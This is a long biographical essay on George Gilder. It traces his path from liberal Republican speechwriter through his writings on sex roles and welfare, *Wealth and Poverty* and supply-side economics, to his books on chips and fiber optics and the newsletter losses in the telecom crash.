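# George Gilder: his career from Republican speechwriter to writer on technology and AI

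## From liberal Republican speechwriter to social conservative, 1960 to 1980

George Gilder (born November 29, 1939) is an American writer on politics, economics and technology. He began in the early 1960s as a liberal Republican, which then meant a moderate who supported civil rights and opposed Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona. During the 1970s he became a social conservative, known for his attacks on feminism and welfare. His 1981 bestseller *Wealth and Poverty* argued for supply-side economics, the view that lower tax rates and lighter regulation raise output by freeing producers. He later wrote books on the microchip (1989) and optical networks (2000). He founded the Discovery Institute, a think tank, with his college roommate Bruce Chapman in 1991, and launched an investment newsletter in 1996. Since about 2018 he has argued that computers cannot think.

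### *Advance* and the Goldwater book

Before graduating from Harvard in 1962, Gilder studied there under Henry Kissinger and, with Chapman, helped start *Advance*, a magazine for Republicans who liked neither Kennedy's liberalism nor Goldwater's conservatism. In "Advance," a 1961 review in The Harvard Crimson, a student critic counted six vague but hopeful pieces on party strategy in 27 pages. The critic complained that the editors never defined a "progressive, liberal Republican" and borrowed the right's own phrases about reckless spending and big government. But the critic praised Gilder's article on a nuclear test ban, which had nothing to do with party politics, as the most sensible treatment of the question yet.

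A year later, Lawrence Feinberg reported in *'Advance' Blast at Congressional Leadership Arouses Republicans* that the magazine's editors had accused the party's leaders in Congress of running a mere holding operation. The leaders had almost no professional staff to draft alternatives to Democratic bills, so they simply opposed the bills. The editors criticized Goldwater most harshly, because they thought his conservatism was "suicidal" at the polls. Richard Nixon, then out of office, wrote to Chapman to praise the magazine. Goldwater also wrote to praise it, which surprised Chapman, and said he largely agreed about what was wrong with the party.

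Goldwater won the presidential nomination in 1964, after voting against that year's Civil Rights Act, and lost 44 states. Chapman and Gilder responded with *The Party That Lost Its Head* (1966). According to Reason's *George Gilder on "The Israel Test," the Internet, and…the Gays?*, their main charge was that the party's new leaders were anti-intellectual. They also questioned the usual account of the takeover, in which journalists gave much of the credit to an organizer named F. Clifton White. According to a 1972 editor's note in the Ripon Forum, the magazine Gilder went on to edit, many conservatives, including Goldwater, told Gilder that the press had overrated White.

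### Whose speeches he wrote

In the 1960s Gilder wrote speeches for Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York, Governor George Romney of Michigan, and Richard Nixon. He was also spokesman for Senator Charles Mathias of Maryland, another liberal Republican.

Some press accounts say Gilder also wrote speeches for Ronald Reagan, but they appear to be wrong. The biography on the Independent Institute's *George F. Gilder* page names Rockefeller, Romney and Nixon as examples and dates the speechwriting to the 1960s. The Acton Institute's *George Gilder* page names the same three men in almost the same words, so the two pages probably share an origin and count as one piece of evidence. Still, a biography of this kind would have every reason to include Reagan if Gilder had written for him. The Independent Institute does mention that Reagan quoted Gilder more than any other living author, according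 to a study it does not identify, and gave him a White House award for entrepreneurs in 1986. Reporters may have mistakenly concluded from Reagan's quotations that Gilder was his speechwriter.

### The day-care veto

By 1971 Gilder was back at Harvard as a fellow of its Institute of Politics and was editing the Forum for the Ripon Society, a research and policy group of young Republican professionals based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The society had promoted several ideas that Nixon took up as president. Its members cared most about one of these, the Family Assistance Plan, which would have paid a minimum income to poor families, including those with a working father.

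On December 9, 1971, Nixon vetoed a child development bill sponsored by Walter Mondale, a Democrat, and Jacob Javits, a liberal Republican. The bill would have spent $2.1 billion in its first year on day-care centers, with charges for families earning more than $4,320. Most liberal Republicans in Congress had voted for it. In January the Ripon Forum (1972) supported the veto in an unsigned editorial. The editors thought Nixon had overdone his warnings about "communal approaches to child rearing," and they admitted that many poor children would otherwise spend the day on the street. But they called the bill a special-interest measure for women who could already find jobs, and gave it the "very lowest priority" at a time of high unemployment. They added that the bill might break up more families by making them less dependent on a male provider.

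The New York Times, United Press and NBC all reported this. On January 5 a sizable part of the society's governing board dissented, led by Patricia Goldman, who chaired its executive committee and had lobbied for the bill. According to the report in the Ripon Forum's *Nixon's California Problem* (1972), the dissenters objected to the passage that readers took as opposition to women working at all, but did not formally renounce the endorsement of the veto.

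Gilder devoted much of the February issue to the quarrel and included a signed reply of his own. A liberal could have made half of its argument. Gilder calculated that a mother on the minimum wage would earn $3,960 a year, while care cost about $2,000 per child, so care for two children would take all her pay. He argued that the gain would go to low-wage employers and to educated women married to men with good jobs. Nixon had just signed a bill giving these women's families a tax deduction for child care, and they would now collect a second subsidy from households with one earner. Gilder wanted the money to go to the Family Assistance Plan. The first social priority, he wrote, was the "elimination of poverty through progressive redistribution of the nation's wealth."

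The other half of the reply, about men, marks the start of his later career. Public charity, he wrote, had long favored women and children over their "shiftless" husbands. A poor woman without a job could still find a purpose in raising her children, but a poor man whose family did not need him had no such purpose and drifted toward drugs, crime and the street. Day care for everyone, he argued, would spread this problem from the ghetto to the lower middle class.

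His opponents disputed the premise that day care would draw women into work, arguing that mothers were already working. In the same issue of the Ripon Forum, Virginia Kerr, a writer who had worked for a day-care lobby, noted that 5.8 million children under six had working mothers, while there were licensed places for about 750,000. Even Orval Hansen, a Republican congressman who had supported the veto, wrote in to say that the lack of care did not stop these mothers from working but did hurt their children. The society's New York chapter wrote that holding women back because there were too few jobs for men was "rank discrimination," whatever the unemployment rate. Gilder replied in a postscript that he did not object to women working, only to spending billions to speed up the trend. Some members took his side, including Josiah Lee Auspitz, a former president of the society, who described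 himself as the partly dependent husband of a working PhD.

Accounts differ on how Gilder left. According to later biographical sketches, the society fired him over the veto article. But in the Ripon Forum's September 1972 issue, *The Nixon Record*, a colleague who signed as D.B. wrote that Gilder was resigning to finish a book on women's issues and that readers could expect him back in about six months. Gilder had by then remained editor for eight months after the veto article appeared, which seems inconsistent with an immediate firing. Still, colleagues often describe a departure kindly in a farewell notice, and Gilder was quite possibly under some pressure to leave.

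### *Sexual Suicide*

The book appeared in November 1973. Gilder set out its argument in a television interview dated 1974, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Woman; Sexual Suicide*. He started from a difference between the sexes that he attributed to evolution. He argued that the male sex drive is impulsive and has no particular direction, while women had to develop a sense of the future because they have always had charge of children. A man gets that sense secondhand, by tying himself to one woman and to children he knows are his. Because she contributes the children, he has to contribute something comparable, and Gilder cited the anthropologist Margaret Mead to argue that in nearly every society men have done this by providing for the family. Gilder therefore believed that being the breadwinner earned a man a place in the family and gave him a reason to keep working and stay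 out of trouble.

Gilder thought welfare and feminism did the same damage, welfare by replacing the father's income and feminism by taking away the earning role that made him worth having. In his view, sexual liberation made things worse because it freed successful older men to leave their wives for younger women. The older wives seldom remarried, and the young men at the bottom found no one to marry. In the interview he proposed child allowances, a mild remedy by later standards and one most other countries already had, so that the state would stop penalizing people for having children.

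The Kirkus Reviews critic, who found the book maddening, noted that Gilder shared many feminist views about men and had very little good to say about his own sex.

Gilder took his evidence from the Census Bureau and federal health statistics. He said that people who had never married made up 14 percent of the population over 14 but 60 percent of criminals, and that they committed almost 90 percent of violent crimes. Single men earned little more than half as much as married men of the same age and qualifications, and had six times as many heart attacks as single women. The heart attack figure compares single men with single women, so it doesn't show whether marriage makes a difference. The crime figures could reflect age rather than marriage, because never-married people and violent criminals are both mostly young. Gilder said that the gap held at every age, but he gave no breakdown in the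 interview.

Gilder saw the most serious problem with his argument, which is selection. Steady men may be more likely to marry than troubled men, in which case marriage gets the credit for a difference that existed before the wedding. Gilder answered that widowers and divorced men soon fall into the same pattern as bachelors, with lower incomes, more illness and more crime, even though widowers did not choose to be single. His reply is fair, and better than most of his critics allowed, but it does not settle the matter. Bereavement can itself damage a man's health and work, and men who divorce were often already in difficulty.

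Feminists disputed both his statistics and his argument. Jan Legnitto, who interviewed him for the California radio station KPFA, challenged his statistics as erroneous, according to the Pacifica Radio Archives. The New York chapter had already raised a deeper objection, which holds even if every number is right, by asking why women should give up chances at work to keep men in order. Gilder replied that women lose too when marriage weakens. He cited polls in which married women were happier than single ones, and he put a woman's chance of remarrying after 40 at about a quarter of a man's. That may be a good reason for a woman to want a lasting marriage, but it is a reason to stay out of a job only if her wages would drive her husband away, and Gilder offered theory and very little data for that link.

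The hostility made him famous. Time called him the nation's leading "male-chauvinist-pig author" and reported that guests at a feminist party in Manhattan repeatedly asked him to leave. He issued a revised version of the book in 1986 as *Men and Marriage*, and by then he had a new audience. On Family Talk's *Men and Marriage*, a radio program with the evangelical psychologist James Dobson, he said that young men were barbarians who invade every society once a generation and that marriage must tame them. He also called feminism a pseudo-religion of people who had lost contact with God. As an editor in 1972, he had no quarrel with women working, but his reputation had since changed. Harvey Mansfield, a conservative political theorist at Harvard, wrote in Policy Review's *Beauty and the Beast* (1987) that Gilder was the one man with the gall, or the courage, to say that a woman's place is in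 the home. Mansfield thought he deserved a hearing, though his arguments had "certain bends, dents, and holes."

### *Visible Man* and the recantation

In *Visible Man: A True Story of Post-Racist America* (1978), Gilder applied the theory to urban black poverty. He argued that welfare now held poor black men back far more than racial prejudice did, because it had made them unnecessary at home. He took this mechanism directly from his 1972 essay on day care. Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main federal welfare program, had for years required that no father live in the house, so a man could often provide best for his children by leaving them. The Supreme Court had since done away with most of that rule, but fathers kept leaving. Gilder's explanation was that a man who feels superfluous soon leaves, whatever the rules allow. He wrote that over 70 percent of poor black children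 had no father at home.

The weak point in Gilder's argument is the claim that welfare drives fathers out of the home. He relied on an older study by Edward Wight Bakke, who had observed unemployed white men losing their standing at home once a female caseworker began planning the budget with their wives. But those men had lost their jobs before they went on relief, and losing work may have mattered more than receiving welfare. Gilder partly conceded this in 1972, when he listed other causes, including the decline of work that needs physical strength and the hold of "racially exclusive unions" on the construction trades. The second of these is hard to reconcile with the subtitle of his 1978 book, *Visible Man: A True Story of Post-Racist America*.

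Gilder's economic views took longest to change. In 1972 he still favored redistribution and thought the poor needed money, and he could still be short with conservatives. When a reader complained that February that the Forum had printed the words "right wing" at least six times in one issue, the reply, in an editor's note, was that *National Review*, the leading conservative magazine, often used the term itself. On March 5, 1982, a year after *Wealth and Poverty*, Gilder published an essay in *National Review* titled "Why I Am Not a Neo-Conservative." He wrote that the men he had dismissed in his youth as right-wing extremists had been "right on almost every major policy issue," and that he had been "nearly always wrong." The issues he named were welfare, Vietnam, defense and Keynesian economics, the doctrine that governments should steer the economy by managing demand.

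## Wealth and Poverty and the moral case for supply-side economics

The Keynesian economics that Gilder renounced in 1982 had been in trouble for most of a decade. In the 1970s the United States had both high unemployment and high inflation. The Keynesian remedy for unemployment was more government spending or lower taxes, which made inflation worse, and the remedy for inflation was the reverse, which made unemployment worse. Naylor (1982), reviewing Gilder's book in *American Capitalism's New Testament*, wrote that Keynesian policy had lost influence partly because of events and partly because of its own "increasingly feeble results."

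### The Laffer curve

The supply-siders thought the problem was too little incentive to produce. They included Robert Bartley, who ran the editorial page of The Wall Street Journal; Jude Wanniski, who wrote for it; and Arthur Laffer, an economist who supplied much of the theory. They argued that people deciding whether to work an extra day or build a second factory look at the marginal tax rate, the rate on the next dollar earned. Inflation was pushing people into higher tax brackets without making them richer. The group wanted tight money to stop inflation and cuts in marginal rates to raise output.

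Wanniski named the Laffer curve in 1978. By his account, Laffer had sketched it on a restaurant napkin four years earlier for an aide in the Ford White House. A government that taxes income at 0 percent collects nothing. It also collects nothing at 100 percent, because nobody would bother to earn taxable income, so revenue peaks at some rate in between.

Suppose a state taxes income at 40 percent and its residents report $100 million, so it collects $40 million. It then raises the rate to 60 percent. Some people work less, others move away or hide their earnings, and reported income drops to $60 million, so the state collects only $36 million. If reported income had dropped only to $80 million, the state would have collected $48 million. In this example, the higher rate reduces revenue only if reported income falls by more than a third. The Laffer curve cannot show which side of the peak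 a country is on, because that depends on how strongly people respond to tax rates.

The supply-side argument was strongest for the highest tax rates. In 1980 the top federal rate on investment income was 70 percent. Cutting it to 50 percent lets an investor keep 50 cents of each extra dollar instead of 30, which raises the reward by two-thirds. Cutting a 20 percent rate to 15 percent raises the reward by only about 6 percent.

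### What Gilder added

This argument about incentives left open whether the people who got rich under lower taxes deserved to. Gilder came to that question from his work on poverty. After *Visible Man*, his 1978 book on welfare and fatherhood, he began another called "The Pursuit of Poverty." In 1980 he became the first head of research at what later became the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, as its chairman, Roger Hertog, recalled at the event for Gilder's *1999 Wriston Lecture*. Basic Books published the second book in early 1981 as *Wealth and Poverty*.

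Gilder wrote that "capitalism begins with giving." An entrepreneur spends money and years of work on a product before knowing whether anyone will buy it. Gilder thought the essence of a gift was "the lack of a predetermined return," so an investment could count as one even if the investor hoped to profit. To succeed, the entrepreneur also has to imagine what other people need. Gilder supported his account of giving with anthropologists' reports of tribal leaders who gave great feasts and expected others to reciprocate. In a later letter to Commentary, he called this material "unfortunately inadequate" and explained that he had meant only to sketch how capitalism began.

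If giving comes first, supply comes before demand, an old doctrine usually credited to the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say. People pay for goods with what they earn by making other goods, so production creates the means to buy. In a later interview, WORLD's *Server system*, Gilder compared demand to gravity because it exists everywhere and explains very little. People always want things, but they can get them only by offering something in exchange. The doctrine is weakest in a depression, when factories and workers stand idle although people still want what they could make. *Sychophantasy in Economics*, a critical review by Kelso and Kelso, opens with Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 remark that plenty was at the nation's doorstep while its use languished "in the very sight of the supply."

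Gilder's case against welfare relied on moral hazard, the idea from insurance that people fully covered against a loss take less care to avoid it. He thought the welfare state had insured people so heavily against poverty, unemployment and family breakdown that it produced more of each. In *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), he wrote that the poor chose leisure "because they are paid to do so," and expressly denied that the cause was moral weakness, though readers often take him to be blaming the poor for bad character. He was less careful in 1994, when he wrote in the Acton Institute's magazine *Religion & Liberty* that what the poor really needed was morals.

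Gilder wrote that the "only dependable route from poverty is always work, family, and faith." To support the first two, he cited a study by Irwin Garfinkel and Robert Haveman of the University of Wisconsin, who compared what people earned with what their age, education and other credentials should have allowed them to earn. By this measure, the poor used less of their capacity than the classes above them, even after corrections for unemployment, disability and presumed discrimination. Husbands worked 50 percent harder than bachelors of similar age, education and skills. Gilder concluded that marriage raises men's work effort by about half, and that keeping families together was therefore the key to reducing poverty. But the study compared different men rather than the same men before and after marriage, so his inference has the same selection problem as his earlier figures on bachelors.

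Gilder also used the family to link the poor and the entrepreneur. The political scientist Edward Banfield had defined the lower class by its inability to plan for the future. Gilder replied that Banfield was really describing single men, and that millions of equally impulsive men began to plan ahead once they had wives and children. A father who works for his children's future and an investor who backs an untested product both give up something now without a guarantee. Gilder thought both needed religious faith. According to Christianity Today's *Where Capitalism and Christianity Meet*, he held that capitalism "thrives" on such faith and "decays without it."

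### Reception and the Reagan connection

The book appeared as Ronald Reagan took office. The Christian Science Monitor's *A visit with a neocapitalist prophet* reported that February that David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, had bought 30 copies for incoming aides. Stockman called the book "Promethean in intellectual power and insight," and Reagan endorsed the praise, according to Dissent's *A Sorcerer in Search of Sources*, a hostile article about Gilder's use of his sources. In The New York Times, Roger Starr called the book "a creed for capitalism worthy of intelligent people." Time called it a Bible for supply-siders and The New Republic attacked it in a cover story, according to Reason's review, *Flawed Manifesto*. It became a New York Times bestseller. The Hillsdale Collegian's *Q & A* puts its sales at over a million copies, and Susan Faludi, a feminist critic unlikely to exaggerate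 Gilder's success, gave a similar figure in *Backlash* (1991).

Part of the book's appeal was that Gilder liked businessmen. Scully (1981), in *Capitalism's Moral Hazard*, compared him with John Kenneth Galbraith, the liberal economist and bestselling author, and thought readers had been waiting for a graceful writer who was not repelled by businessmen. Phyllis Schlafly, who led the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, promised in her review, also titled *Wealth and Poverty*, that readers would never again feel "defensive or apologetic" about capitalism.

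Reagan's tax policy came from Representative Jack Kemp and Senator William Roth, who proposed in 1977 to cut income tax rates by about 30 percent. Reagan campaigned on their plan in 1980, before *Wealth and Poverty* came out. Gilder "elaborated and fortified" the argument for the plan, as Voegeli (2026) wrote in *The Political Contradictions of Trumpism*.

The Independent Institute's claim that Reagan quoted Gilder more than any other living author has less support. The legal scholar Peter Huber had made the same claim in October 1999, when he introduced Gilder at the Manhattan Institute's lecture, at a dinner in Gilder's honor. Reagan certainly quoted Gilder, but Huber cited no source, and neither he nor the Independent Institute gives a count. Until someone checks the ranking against Reagan's published speeches, it is best treated as praise rather than established fact.

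### Michael Walzer's review

Michael Walzer, a political philosopher on the democratic left, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books on April 2, 1981, under the title "Life with Father." Gilder had written that the poor needed "the spur of their poverty." Walzer asked why, then, there had been poor people before there was a welfare state, since they had always had that spur. Gilder gives a partial answer in the book, that earlier generations of the poor did work their way up, but this doesn't account for the many others who worked hard all their lives and stayed poor.

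Walzer was willing to grant that husbands work harder than bachelors, though he noted that Hobbes, Locke and Spinoza never married. He added that people also seem to work harder when they have a say in running their workplace. If harder work justifies patriarchal families, it justifies democratic workplaces equally well, but Gilder did not discuss such workplaces.

The most damaging passage concerns taxes. Gilder imagined Galbraith investing a million dollars of his own money to publish his own books and netting only $5,719 after tax, even with a bestseller in the second year. Yet Gilder told the poor that in business "the sky is the limit." Walzer wrote that if the tax figures were right, the founders of some 400,000 small businesses a year must be insane. Gilder praised entrepreneurs for defying the odds, so he might have replied that hope drives them more than calculation does. But people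 who ignore the odds may well ignore the tax rate too, and if they do, it is hard to see why cutting it would produce many more of them. Gilder never quite reconciled his view of entrepreneurs as heroes with the supply-side assumption that they respond to small changes in reward.

Walzer also thought Gilder had left out power. Entrepreneurs want to die rich, he argued, so once they succeed they ask the government to protect them. Gilder largely accepted this. In his letter to Commentary, which answered a different critic, he wrote that greed leads people to seek "unearned benefits" from the state. He relied on a shared moral and religious order to restrain them, whereas Walzer relied on voters. Walzer cited the English historian R. H. Tawney, who had written that risk is bracing for a man who chooses it, but that most employees bear risks their employers chose for them. Walzer saw the welfare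 state as a democratic answer to this. Gilder wrote in the same letter that capitalism is "more fully democratic than any electoral system" because it responds to what consumers buy. That is true only in a limited sense, since a rich consumer has far more influence than a poor one.

As for gifts, Walzer said that he gave dinner parties to please his guests, and that "let the diner beware" was not the rule at his table. Customers, by contrast, get only what they pay for. Gilder's definition does seem too broad, because a gambler also pays before knowing the return. Gilder made a better argument in WORLD, where he said that profit measures how much more a product is worth to its buyers than it cost to make, which a gambler's winnings do not. But that argument depends on the product's usefulness to customers, so it applies equally to a producer who cares only about money.

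### Ayn Rand and self-interest

Other defenders of capitalism disliked the word "altruism." The best known was the novelist Ayn Rand, who held that each person's own life and happiness are the proper standard of morality. Gilder has said for years, including in the Atlas Society interview *Does Envy Fuel Anti-Zionism?*, that Rand devoted her last speech to attacking him.

The text of that speech does not support his account. In *The Sanction of the Victims*, her last public lecture, given in November 1981, Rand called altruism "incompatible with capitalism, and with businessmen," but she mentioned neither Gilder nor his book. WORLD probably dates the attack to 1982 because Rand's associate Leonard Peikoff read the same lecture in Boston on April 25 of that year, after her death on March 6, as New Ideal's *Reaching Active Minds* records. Gilder may have been thinking of *The Age of Mediocrity*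 (Rand, 1981), which attacked the religious right and its veneration of the family. That talk is more likely to have included remarks about him, although the Ayn Rand Institute's short summary does not name him either.

Rand and Gilder did disagree, whatever she said about the book, but less than it sounds. Rand defined altruism as the doctrine that a man must sacrifice himself for others, and said explicitly that it did not mean consideration for other people. She argued that a businessman who practiced it would be bankrupt within months. Gilder used the word to mean something close to consideration for others. Both admired entrepreneurs and thought them morally superior to their critics, but Gilder justified profit by the service that earns it, and Rand by the producer's right to live for himself. She quoted an ally who called appeals to economic progress or the end of poverty "purely collectivist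 justifications."

Gilder replied that Rand's own heroes lead sacrificial lives, and he placed himself nearer to her than to Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist who explained markets by self-interest. In Commentary he argued that self-interest exists under every economic system, so it cannot explain why capitalism succeeds. Greedy people, he argued, want guaranteed returns, and the state is the best place to get them. He concluded that self-interest, left to itself, leads "like an invisible hand" to socialism, reversing Smith's use of the phrase. Smith could have replied that self-interest takes different forms under different rules, and that a baker who can neither steal nor obtain a monopoly has to bake good bread. Gilder conceded in the letter that the rule of law was a precondition of prosperity.

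### Tax cuts and revenue

Reagan signed the main tax cut in August 1981. It lowered income tax rates by about 23 percent over three years and the top rate from 70 to 50 percent. Individual income tax receipts fell from about 9 percent of national output in 1981 to about 7.5 percent in 1984, although the deep recession of 1981 and 1982 caused part of the drop.

Economists measure how people respond to tax rates by the percentage their reported income rises when the share they keep rises by 1 percent. In the example of the 40 and 60 percent rates, this number has to exceed 1 for the higher rate to bring in less than the lower one. Emmanuel Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz reviewed the research in 2012 and put the best estimates between 0.12 and 0.40. Most tax cuts therefore lose revenue, but less than they would if people didn't change their behavior. Gregory Mankiw, who chaired George W.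 Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, and Matthew Weinzierl calculated in 2004 that growth eventually recovers about 17 percent of the cost of a cut in taxes on labor and about half the cost of a cut in taxes on capital.

The highest rates may be an exception. Peter Diamond and Saez estimated in 2011 that revenue from top earners peaks at a combined rate of about 73 percent. The old 70 percent federal rate plus state taxes could have exceeded that for some investors.

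### *The Spirit of Enterprise*

Gilder kept defending the tax cuts. Huber described a 1984 debate at Harvard in which Galbraith said the country was headed for ruin, while Gilder predicted that productivity would rise, the stock market would boom and the debt would disappear. The stock market did boom, but the debt grew faster than the economy until 1993, and it shrank in the later 1990s only after two tax increases and years of strong growth.

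In *The Spirit of Enterprise* (1984), Gilder turned from tax rates to the entrepreneurs he expected lower rates to free. The book is largely a collection of their stories. One of its heroes is J. R. Simplot, an Idaho farmer who made a fortune in frozen french fries and then invested some of it in Micron Technology, a young memory-chip maker in Boise. Gilder found that many of the most inventive entrepreneurs of the time worked in electronics, and he could not explain their work without learning how a chip works. He spent much of the next five years studying the semiconductor industry.

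## The technology books, the investment newsletter and the telecom crash

Gilder already knew a little about the chip industry from Peter Sprague, the chairman of National Semiconductor, who had told him about it while Gilder was writing *Wealth and Poverty*, according to Bethell's 1999 profile, *Capitol Ideas*. Gilder had a framed line from William Blake above his bed, about seeing a world in a grain of sand, and he was delighted that chips are mostly silicon, which comes from sand. He had not been strong in physics at Harvard. He told Bethell that he got through hard books by holding on to the parts he could follow, working out in general what the equations were doing, and moving on.

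Gilder's main guide was Carver Mead, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. Around 1970, Mead worked out that transistors would run faster and use less power as they shrank, at a time when many engineers expected very small ones to overheat or fail. He and Lynn Conway wrote a 1980 textbook that taught students to design a chip and leave the manufacturing to someone else.

### The overthrow of matter

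*Microcosm* (1989) begins with the claim that the most important event of the twentieth century was the overthrow of matter, as Gilder recalled in his 1999 lecture at the Manhattan Institute. This was partly a claim about physics, since quantum theory had replaced Newton's solid atoms with nearly empty ones. It was also a claim about economics, since a chip contains very little material, all of it common, and buyers pay for the pattern that engineers put on it. Gilder thought the rest of the economy was going the same way. He cited an Ernst & Young survey in which American output per person rose from about $19,000 to $27,000 between 1977 and 1997 while the weight of that output fell by 23 percent. But a country can also make its output lighter by importing its steel or by spending more on doctors and lawyers.

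Gilder also thought that cheap chips would take power away from large organizations. He argued from what he called the law of the microcosm, which he restated in *Fiber Keeps Its Promise* (Gilder, 1997) for the magazine Forbes ASAP. Under this law, a chip's cost-effectiveness rises with the square of the number of transistors on it, so ten times as many transistors should make a chip a hundred times as cost-effective. If the law holds, the best computer is a single chip that anyone can buy, and people at the edges of an organization no longer depend on a big machine at the center.

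Gilder (1992) said in *Revolution in Technology*, a speech to the Society of Actuaries, that mainframes with simple terminals attached held almost all computer power in 1977 and less than 1 percent in 1987. That is a fair description of the personal computer's first decade, but the move away from shared machines did not prove to be a law. Desktop computers sit idle most of the time, and once networks were fast enough, companies found it cheaper to share processors in large data centers. Cheap communication, which was Gilder's next big prediction, partly reversed the shift to desktop computing.

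The idea for that prediction came from Peter Huber, the legal scholar who later introduced the 1999 lecture. At a New York club, Huber took five minutes to explain to Gilder that cheap chips would decentralize communications networks as they had decentralized computing. A phone company runs everyone's line to a few large exchanges when switches are expensive, but users can connect to one another through many small switches once these cost almost nothing. Gilder added a chapter on the death of television to *Microcosm*, then expanded it into *Life After Television* (1990).

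Gilder thought television would be displaced, as the mainframe computer had been. By his count, 14,000 local stations and a few networks sent programs to sets that could only receive them. He expected every living room to have a "telecomputer" that could send as well as receive, and could reach any film archive or university classroom in the world.

### *Telecosm* and the colors of light

*Telecosm* (2000) opens with the words "The computer age is over," according to a review on Slashdot. In the book, Gilder asks what each era has in abundance and what it lacks. He argues that in every era the price of one important thing collapses, and the businesses that use it lavishly beat the ones that economize on it. In the computer age this was the transistor, whose price, by his figures, fell from about $7 to less than a millionth of a cent in 35 years. People could waste transistors on solitaire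 and spell-checking, but their time remained scarce, so a good product used the abundant thing to save the customer's time.

Gilder turned next to bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second. In an interview kept in Elon University's database of internet predictions, he said, "The wasters of bandwidth will win," and he expected them to beat the people inventing ways to compress data. He was wrong about compression, since every video service now depends on it.

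His confidence came from a change in optical fiber, which carries data as pulses of laser light. Around 1990 the electronics attached to a fiber could handle only a few billion pulses a second. Light also fades with distance, so equipment along the route had to turn the pulses into electricity, strengthen them and turn them back into light. Wavelength-division multiplexing gets around the first limit by sending many colors of light down the same fiber, each carrying its own data, and separating them at the far end. On its own, this would have required separate amplifying equipment for every color. But a short stretch of glass containing the metal erbium, powered by a small laser, can strengthen scores of colors at once without converting them to electricity. A company could then multiply the capacity of fiber already in the ground mostly by changing the equipment attached to it.

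A fiber carrying sixteen colors of light can transmit sixteen times as much data as a fiber carrying one. In 1999, after visiting Lucent, the equipment maker that had inherited Bell Labs, Gilder said that a fiber could now carry 1,000 colors at 10 billion bits a second each, or 10 trillion in all. At that rate, a cable with 864 fibers could carry 8.6 quadrillion bits a second.

Gilder's best call was that optical fiber would carry many signals at once, each on its own color of light. In the early 1990s engineers at Bellcore, the phone companies' research laboratory, summoned him to explain that he was wrong to assume that tuning in to one color was simpler than picking out a time slot in a single fast stream. In 1996 three laboratories each announced that they had used many colors to send a trillion bits a second down one fiber, and carriers were already installing the first systems.

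### The bandwidth law and the traffic

In the 1997 article, Gilder predicted that the combined bandwidth of the world's communications networks would triple every year for 25 years, or grow 243-fold every five years. But in the 1999 lecture, he said that internet traffic was growing a thousandfold every five years. According to *From Here to Infinity*, The Village Voice's review of *Telecosm*, the book says the amount of data that networks can carry doubles every four or five months.

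| Rate | What grows | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilder, 1997 | Capacity | 3-fold | 243-fold |
| Gilder, 1999 | Traffic | about 4-fold | 1,000-fold |
| *Telecosm*, 2000 | Capacity | 5- to 8-fold | 4,000- to 33,000-fold |
| Yearly doubling | Either | 2-fold | 32-fold |

Capacity is what the links could carry if they were full, and traffic is what people send. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), by Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs, was one of surprisingly few attempts to measure traffic. It estimated that traffic was about doubling each year, while most of the industry believed it was doubling every three or four months.

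The industry's figure had once been right. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) estimated in *Growth of the Internet* that traffic on the main American networks rose from 16 terabytes in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996, roughly ninetyfold in two years. Growth then slowed, and traffic in December 2000 was between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes. Yearly doubling from 1996 would have produced 24,000, and Gilder's rate of a thousandfold every five years would have produced more than 370,000. The estimates are rough because most carriers kept their numbers secret, but no plausible error is large enough to explain the gap between them and Gilder's figure.

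Gilder's 1997 law was about capacity, and there he did better. Odlyzko reported in *Internet growth* that capacity on the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States grew by 165 percent a year from 1996 to early 2001, while traffic grew by 88 percent. At those rates, capacity grows about 130-fold in five years and traffic about 23-fold. Odlyzko thought the pattern was general, though a single link is weak evidence. Users like spare capacity because it makes their connections faster, but for a company selling capacity, the same trend means that customers use a shrinking share of what it has built.

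Many executives did not foresee the telecom crash. James Crowe headed Level 3, a fiber company that Gilder recommended. In late 2000 he told analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fiber therefore could not possibly meet demand.

### The Gilder Technology Report

Gilder launched the Gilder Technology Report, a monthly newsletter, with Forbes in 1996. It came out of an old textile mill in Housatonic, Massachusetts, cost $295 a year, and combined explanations of new technology with a list of companies he expected to profit from it. Huber put its readership at about 30,000 in October 1999.

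The early results were excellent. Gilder had championed Qualcomm, a San Diego company whose system lets many phones share the same frequencies by giving each call its own code. By his account, critics including a Stanford department head said it violated the laws of physics. The system worked, and he told the Manhattan Institute audience that his readers had made about ten times their money.

As the readership grew, a stock often jumped as soon as Gilder added it to his list, a pattern traders called the Gilder effect. The jumps made his record look better than the returns his subscribers could get, because those who bought after reading the newsletter paid the higher price. In 2000 he bought The American Spectator, a conservative monthly, and gave it more technology coverage. He sold it back to its founder, R. Emmett Tyrrell, after the crash.

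*Telecosm* came out in September 2000, six months after technology stocks had peaked, and named nine "stars of the telecosm." *What happened to tech's biggest fan?* (Futrelle, 2002) listed their losses as of April 2002. Qualcomm was down 34 percent, Texas Instruments 49 percent, and the other seven between 85 and 99 percent. An investor who put the same amount into each would have lost 82 percent, while the Nasdaq index lost a little over half. Futrelle also noted that Qualcomm was still up more than 800 percent since Gilder first mentioned it.

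The worst of the nine was Global Crossing, which had borrowed heavily to lay undersea cables and filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Companies usually sold undersea capacity on 25-year contracts. Odlyzko had warned that a customer whose traffic doubled every year would need almost ten times as much capacity within three years, so such a contract would meet the customer's needs for only about three years.

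Gilder's newsletters fell from 110,000 subscribers at their peak to 8,500 by October 2003, according to a New York Times report quoted in Om.co's *George Gilder, deconstructed*. WBUR's *The Gilder Boom* (2003) noted that he also lost his own fortune, which suggests that he believed what he told his readers.

### Why the suppliers failed

Gilder did not think the crash had refuted him. In *Beyond the Telechasm*, a 2002 article from the new afterword to *Telecosm*, he wrote that the collapse in the price of bandwidth was "exactly the consummation that I have been seeking and predicting." He thought the technology had succeeded, and he blamed the government for what happened to the companies.

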